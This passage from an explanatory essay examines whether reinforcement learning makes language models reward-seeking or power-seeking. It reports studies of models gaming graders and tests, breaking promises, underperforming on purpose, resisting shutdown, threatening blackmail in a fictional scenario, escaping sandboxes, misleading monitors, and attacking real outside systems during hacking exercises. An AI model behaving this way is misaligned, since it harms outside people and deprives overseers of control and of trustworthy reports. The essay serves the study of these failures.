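If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed neither the grader nor the users would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap. To compare tasks, the researchers usually converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

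They applied the method to four *checkpoints*, copies of o3 that OpenAI saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, every pairing of four parties and both directions of conflict. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law that served as a control. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints against every other party. The gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little.

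This pattern is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, because they would then have responded more to the other parties' preferences too. The researchers also checked other explanations, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other coding tasks, including one built from ordinary programming exercises.

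The task with the promise also served as a test of honesty. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it needs in order to finish its work. Documents told one copy that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and told another copy the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
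|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Learning that the grader rewards finishing had little effect on the late checkpoint, which had broken its promise nearly as often before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise far more often. The same model can therefore look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it has learned about the grader. The gap between these two conditions also widened from the early to the late checkpoint in a task that pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports.

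To validate the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favored the party it was trained to please. On the other three coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to weaker training of that version and partly to the original model's tendency to favor the grader.

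A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to *reward-hack*, that is, to get reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the programming problems. After this training, the average grader gap on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This difference matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to reward-hack more strongly. The documents in the experiment never mentioned the hacks, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something broader than how to edit test files.

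### What could have caused the rise

The o3 results fit the prediction that training favors reward-seeking, but they can't show that variety is the reason. Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints from one run rather than runs with more and less varied environments. The later checkpoints had more training of every kind, so the model could have become more sensitive to its grader because it met more tasks, spent longer on the same ones, got better at recognizing when it was being graded, or discovered more flaws in the grading.

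The reward-hacking models give some reason to take the last explanation seriously. Redwood trained them on programming tasks scored by unit tests, a much narrower range than the diversity reply describes, and one of them still developed a very large grader gap. Extreme variety doesn't seem necessary for a large gap, at least when the grader is easy to exploit.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not replicate. This makes it harder to treat the o3 result as typical of reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from it which difference between the models matters. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training method extensively to get reliable results, and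 they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup rather than an absence of reward-seeking.

A direct test of the diversity hypothesis would train copies of one model with equal compute, for example one on ten environments and another on a thousand, while keeping the rate of grading errors the same. It would then measure the grader gap on tasks that neither copy had seen. *Physics of RL* proposes a related series of experiments. Researchers would first make reward-seeking useful and fairly common in a small language model, then train it on individual environments to measure the skill gap and the transfer. Finally, they would check whether larger sets of environments allow reward-seeking to prevail even when it is rarer at the start.

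Adding variety also corrects reward-seeking less reliably than it corrected the mouse that ran to the corner. Developers could correct the mouse by moving the cheese, because running to the corner then earned nothing, but they can't easily create a training task in which doing what the grader rewards goes unrewarded. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that a broader training distribution may not remove reward-seeking. With a more accurate grader, reward-seeking would no longer earn more than pursuing the intended goal, but a reward-seeker that correctly judged what the grader rewards would still earn full reward.

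### When nothing is grading

Reward-seeking is at least as general as premise 2a requires, but this doesn't determine how a reward-seeker would behave in deployment. The office robot had a similar problem when a customer's bin had no sensor, because every policy earned zero reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* acknowledges that it is ambiguous what a reward-seeker does when no reward exists.

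A model that seeks reward may continue to act as if it were in training, because it can't be sure that it isn't. Suppose it assigns probability q to its current answer being graded. The expected reward from an action is then q times the reward that the action would earn if graded, so the same action is best for any q above zero. A model that cared only about reward would therefore behave as well at q = 0.01 as at q = 1.

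A model with even a weak second motive might stop working carefully when it is unlikely to be graded. Suppose careful work would earn 0.5 more than careless work if graded, and the model also has a slight preference for finishing quickly, worth 0.02 on the same scale. When it is sure of being graded, it works carefully. When the probability of being graded is q = 0.01, careful work adds only 0.005 on average, less than the 0.02 from finishing quickly, so the model rushes. Its behavior can thus change sharply in deployment even though its motives stay the same.

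The model must also have some idea of what the grader would reward. A comment on *Physics of RL* suggests that a reward-seeker without a grader might imagine what a good grader would reward, and behave well. But it might equally imagine the careless automated tests from its training. Puria (2026) argues in *Puria's Shortform* that models strongly adapt their behavior to whichever authority they think is judging them. On this view, overly literal obedience to automated graders may stay mostly confined to settings that appear to have them. Puria worries that removing a model's general knowledge of automated grading might cause the same literal obedience to spread to its work for people.

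The *behavioral selection model*, which *Fitness-Seekers* summarizes, helps explain why training can leave a model's motives undetermined. It describes a causal chain in which a motive leads to actions, the actions earn reward, the reward strengthens the motive, and the motive then influences what the model does in deployment. *Fitness-seekers* want something on this chain, such as reward. *Schemers* seek reward as a means to gain influence in deployment, which they could use later to get something else they want. A patchwork of other motives may also happen to produce the right actions. All of these can do equally well in training, so which one results depends on what the learning method favors for reasons other than training performance. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a schemer's reasoning about when to stop seeking reward might fade because it is never needed in training.

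Even fitness-seekers differ in their goals. One might seek reward on the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. Another might seek only the return credited to its next action. These two behave identically in training when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is common for language models. A third might seek to be the model that developers deploy, and would give up reward to be deployed.

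An "honest test" could expose some of these differences. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A model that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects developers not to deploy it afterward, while a model that wants to be deployed should leave the reward alone. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model that expects developers to interrupt it might behave well for that reason.

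The length of an episode also affects whether a reward-seeker would seek power. A model that has finished a task and received its reward loses nothing if an operator switches it off. If the tests that determine the reward haven't run yet, the model would lose its whole reward, so it has a reason to resist. A model that gets its reward after an hour's work has little time to take power, but one that treats months of deployment as a single episode might find that taking control of the grading is the surest way to a high score. The power-seeking theorems can't be used to tell which case applies, because they take the agent's goal and time horizon as given.

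Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers fitness-seekers more likely than schemers and easier to defend against. Separate copies of a reward-seeker generally don't share a goal, since each seeks reward for its own actions, and many fitness-seekers could be satisfied with modest resources. A copy monitoring another would usually get more reward by reporting misbehavior than by hiding it, at least while people can still recognize it. But the essay predicts an enormous risk of losing control of fitness-seekers that are far more capable than humans.

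Developers could also make the problem harder to see by training against its visible signs. *Fitness-Seekers* warns that if they keep penalizing models for seizing reward in tests that honestly offer it, they might get a model that no longer believes such offers, or one that is willing to give up reward to gain influence in deployment.

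## Language models in situations unlike their training

Deployed language models regularly encounter combinations of instructions, tools and obstacles that none of their training tasks contained. If a model pursues a goal there, its behavior should change when different actions would serve that goal. If it follows a habit, the behavior may continue even where it achieves nothing, and a small change in wording or timing may interrupt it. The two are hard to tell apart because developers rarely publish their training tasks, which leaves outsiders to guess how new a situation is, and because a habit such as "keep trying until the task is done" looks much like a goal.

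### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran a test that resembles the off switch in the power-seeking theorems. As Thorstad describes it, 13 leading models worked through a list of math problems, running a short script to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that the next use of the script would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

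The models had probably never faced a conflict between finishing a task and shutting down. Many training tasks put obstacles between the model and the answer, but presumably few of those obstacles are the model's own shutdown. The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have treated the shutdown script like any other obstacle.

Changing the instructions helps separate these explanations. Telling models to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task reduced the figure only to 67%. It fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, and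 the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the model would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

An agent that wanted to protect its future should have resisted more when it learned that shutdown meant deletion. A model that was unsure which of two instructions took priority would behave much as these models did. A third possibility is that the clearer wording made the exercise look like a test of obedience, and the models complied because they adapt to their grader.

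A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) describes when an agent would resist shutdown regardless of its instructions. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad compares an agent that doesn't fit this description to a dog that would rather eat something foul but drops it when asked. Similarly, a model can prefer to finish its task and still stop on request.

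Thorstad also warns against drawing large conclusions from one task that harmed nobody, especially since most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. The warning is fair, but the three models that resisted most were also the three most capable, which is less reassuring.

An earlier test by Lynch and colleagues (2025) looks more like planning for survival. Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. A threat is useful only as a means to something else, so this isn't a case of clearing an obstacle in the usual way. But the emails provided both a motive for blackmail and the information needed to carry it out, and a language model's training text includes many stories in which those two facts lead to blackmail.

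### Misconduct that spreads from cheating

Nobody outside the companies knows what the models in the shutdown tests had learned from training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, controlled what its models learned. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through extra training on invented documents. They then gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose tests it could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

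Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, repeated the experiment on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. In one setup, the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, but all four models learned to cheat in most training runs. In another, the only information about the exploits came from about 70,000 invented documents, and both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither gpt-oss model did.

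The researchers then ran a set of misconduct tests, including one for framing a colleague and one for disrupting a monitor:

| Model | Source of the exploits | Average misconduct | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

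Some of this misconduct had other causes. The researchers also ran the same training with the exploits disabled. Compared with those runs, misconduct clearly rose in Olmo 32B after training on documents, but the rise was less certain in Olmo 7B, whose comparison model had also drifted toward misconduct. In Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b, the documents alone raised average misconduct before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic hadn't found in its own model. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat but its misconduct fell.

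Training had never rewarded these models for framing anyone, so the behavior must have spread from something else they learned. A loose association between cheating and other kinds of wrongdoing fits the results better than a single new goal, such as gaining power. Disabling a monitor would serve that goal at least as well as framing a colleague, yet the worst Olmo model disabled a monitor in 4% of tests and framed a colleague in 65%.

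*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also finds that shortcuts learned in training transfer to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". The language models in the study were trained in four environments with loopholes, where they learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only in test-like situations or altering an exposed score. In several cases, the shortcuts were more persistent when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than by imitating another model.

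Larger models can carry a habit of cheating into situations very unlike their training. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat more readily and put it in a simulated cybersecurity exercise that it couldn't complete honestly. Under the instructions, exploiting an unrelated weakness wouldn't count. The variant still attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, according to Anthropic, while none of the eight production models in the comparison did. A habit of cheating would explain this, but so would reward-seeking, if the variant expected an automatic check to accept the answer regardless of how it was obtained.

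### Before and after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning pushes models toward power-seeking, later checkpoints should show more of it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI compared checkpoints from part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. In one test, the model can gain influence through a survey it answers privately, which will determine what powers it gets in a later deployment. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will refuse those powers if the answers look too power-seeking, so the model has a reason to falsify the copy.

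As training continued, o3 reasoned more and more about hidden monitoring and about what the test might reward. Its rate of misaligned actions went up and down but showed no significant net change. The rate was high throughout, which left less room for an increase, and the comparison covers only part of o3's training. The result still counts against the prediction that more optimization steadily produces more power-seeking. In a wider set of alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On ordinary engineering tasks, o3 also reasoned more about oversight and rewards in general.

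Another OpenAI test gives better evidence of behavior aimed at consequences. The model answers technical questions after learning that a high score will keep it from being deployed. By the end of capabilities training, o3 deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of runs. The released model, which had also gone through safety training, did so in 10.8%. OpenAI thinks the model did this at least partly because of the effect on its deployment or abilities, and the behavior persisted under many changes to the test. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a *low* score would block deployment, they no longer saw reasoning about evaluation increase over training.

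The same later training had the opposite effect in a test that strongly pushes the model toward a goal and tempts it to falsify a log. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and mentions of graders and monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model acquired better reasons for behaving well or just stopped writing such thoughts down.

OpenAI also ran two of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 study on o3 and found no misaligned behavior. This result doesn't contradict the study, because o3 had very rarely succeeded in cheating during that part of its training.

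### Exercises that reached real systems

In 2026, several models faced a situation that neither their developers nor their testers had planned. All were doing a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model has to retrieve secret information, the flag, from a target machine. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during such exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

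| Model | What was unusual | What it did | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A real internet behind an exercise described as offline | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | A flat statement that the system was real |
| Internal research model | Its target switched off midway | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognized a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the setting was real |
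| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took and altered user data | A note that access was prohibited |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outside system | Not replayed |

The models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as covered by the exercise. In replays, evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, and the model kept interacting with the company's system in about two thirds of runs. When the system displayed a notice that access wasn't permitted, the model continued in only about 23% of runs, mostly to read pages or data. Its behavior therefore depended on permission but hardly on whether the target was real, which is reasonable in a professional security test only if somebody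 has actually given permission.

Mythos 5, by contrast, kept writing that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic showed each result the model had received from its tools, without the surrounding context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1%, described 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest.

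An honest mistake could explain some of this gap. The copies hadn't read the prompt, which said there was no internet access, and Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations. Suppose a model has learned to expect that 9,999 out of 10,000 such networks are simulated, and then sees evidence that is 100 times more likely on a real network than on a simulated one. By Bayes' rule, it should still put the chance that the network is real at about 1%. The model would be reasoning well from a training distribution that no longer applies, like the robot that keeps choosing between two chutes when neither leads to a sensor.

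Other findings don't fit this explanation well. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the software, it acknowledged possible effects on the real world in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions, but this fell to nearly zero later in the run, as the evidence mounted. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted that harm was possible and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

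Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning.

### Telling the model that its target was real

Anthropic tested whether the false belief had caused the attacks by adding signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software. With these signs, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without them. It stopped continuing on the same route only when a line stated outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated route to publish the software in 22% of runs.

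After a different incident in July 2026, AISI found a similar mismatch between what the model said and did. This time the internet access was intentional. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters switched off. By the institute's count, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Those 17 came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

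Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case from just before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, saying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to supply the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. In separate copies of the situation, they asked the model whether the attack would harm anyone.

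With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, which includes preparing one, in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm real people.

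At least three explanations remain. Mythos 5 might classify the attack as harmful but give the flag priority. It might fail to apply that classification while carrying out a plan. Or it might have correctly identified the replay as a simulation and treated the clarifications as part of the story. Järviniemi and colleagues believe that awareness of being in a simulation doesn't undermine their main findings about Mythos 5, but they can't rule out some influence.

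The explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, which is hard to reconcile with a model pursuing the flag above all else. Anthropic's replays also suggest that recent activity matters more than a stable ranking of goals. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a user message limiting the exercise to the named systems, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed that message. The instruction was the same in both cases, so a model that weighed the flag against its instructions had no obvious reason to decide differently. The difference would be expected from a model that tends to continue whatever it has been doing.

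Another rule that fits is "anything not expressly forbidden is allowed", which graded tasks could easily teach. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for mild cases in which the model recognized a constraint and argued its way around it. In the most common kind, 42% of these cases, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for violations. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they don't have access to the training data that could confirm this.

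### How far the pursuit went

The incidents include instrumental behavior. When its plan required an account and a way to pay for something, Mythos 5 looked for both, although nobody had asked it to. It had evidently learned to get what a task needs, even in a situation where no training task had put it. This behavior is more than a fixed sequence of actions, and it is closer to goal pursuit than the maze agents' habits are.

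But it sought those resources for the next step of the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between copies in its four incidents. Some of the models were also willing to quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit when it realized that its target was unreachable, and made seven more attempts to quit after that. The internal research model had no approved way to stop, so the researchers replayed its run with an instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty. The model ended the task in every replay, within four turns of losing its target. An agent that valued access to outside systems for later use would have had a reason to keep running.

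Some models were willing to cross boundaries in ordinary software and data tasks as well as in hacking exercises. Anthropic set tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment it works in. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

AISI tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. In runs without an attempt, Opus 5 and several others mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable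 model might overcome.

These percentages are poor estimates of what the models would do in real use. In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, far above their rates in AISI's test. Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so AISI can't say how much of their improvement would remain in a situation that didn't look like a test.

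There is better evidence that training can change the behavior. Anthropic built some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get around the obstacle. To measure the effect of these tasks, the researchers compared a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning with two continuations of it, the released model and a version trained with more of these tasks. They scored all three for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model about 4.1, and the version trained with more of these tasks about 2.8.

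The score fell even during ordinary training, which is further evidence against a steady drift toward worse behavior. It fell much more when training covered the situation in which a model should stop. Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5 but did not use them to train the version it released, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers that decision a mistake.
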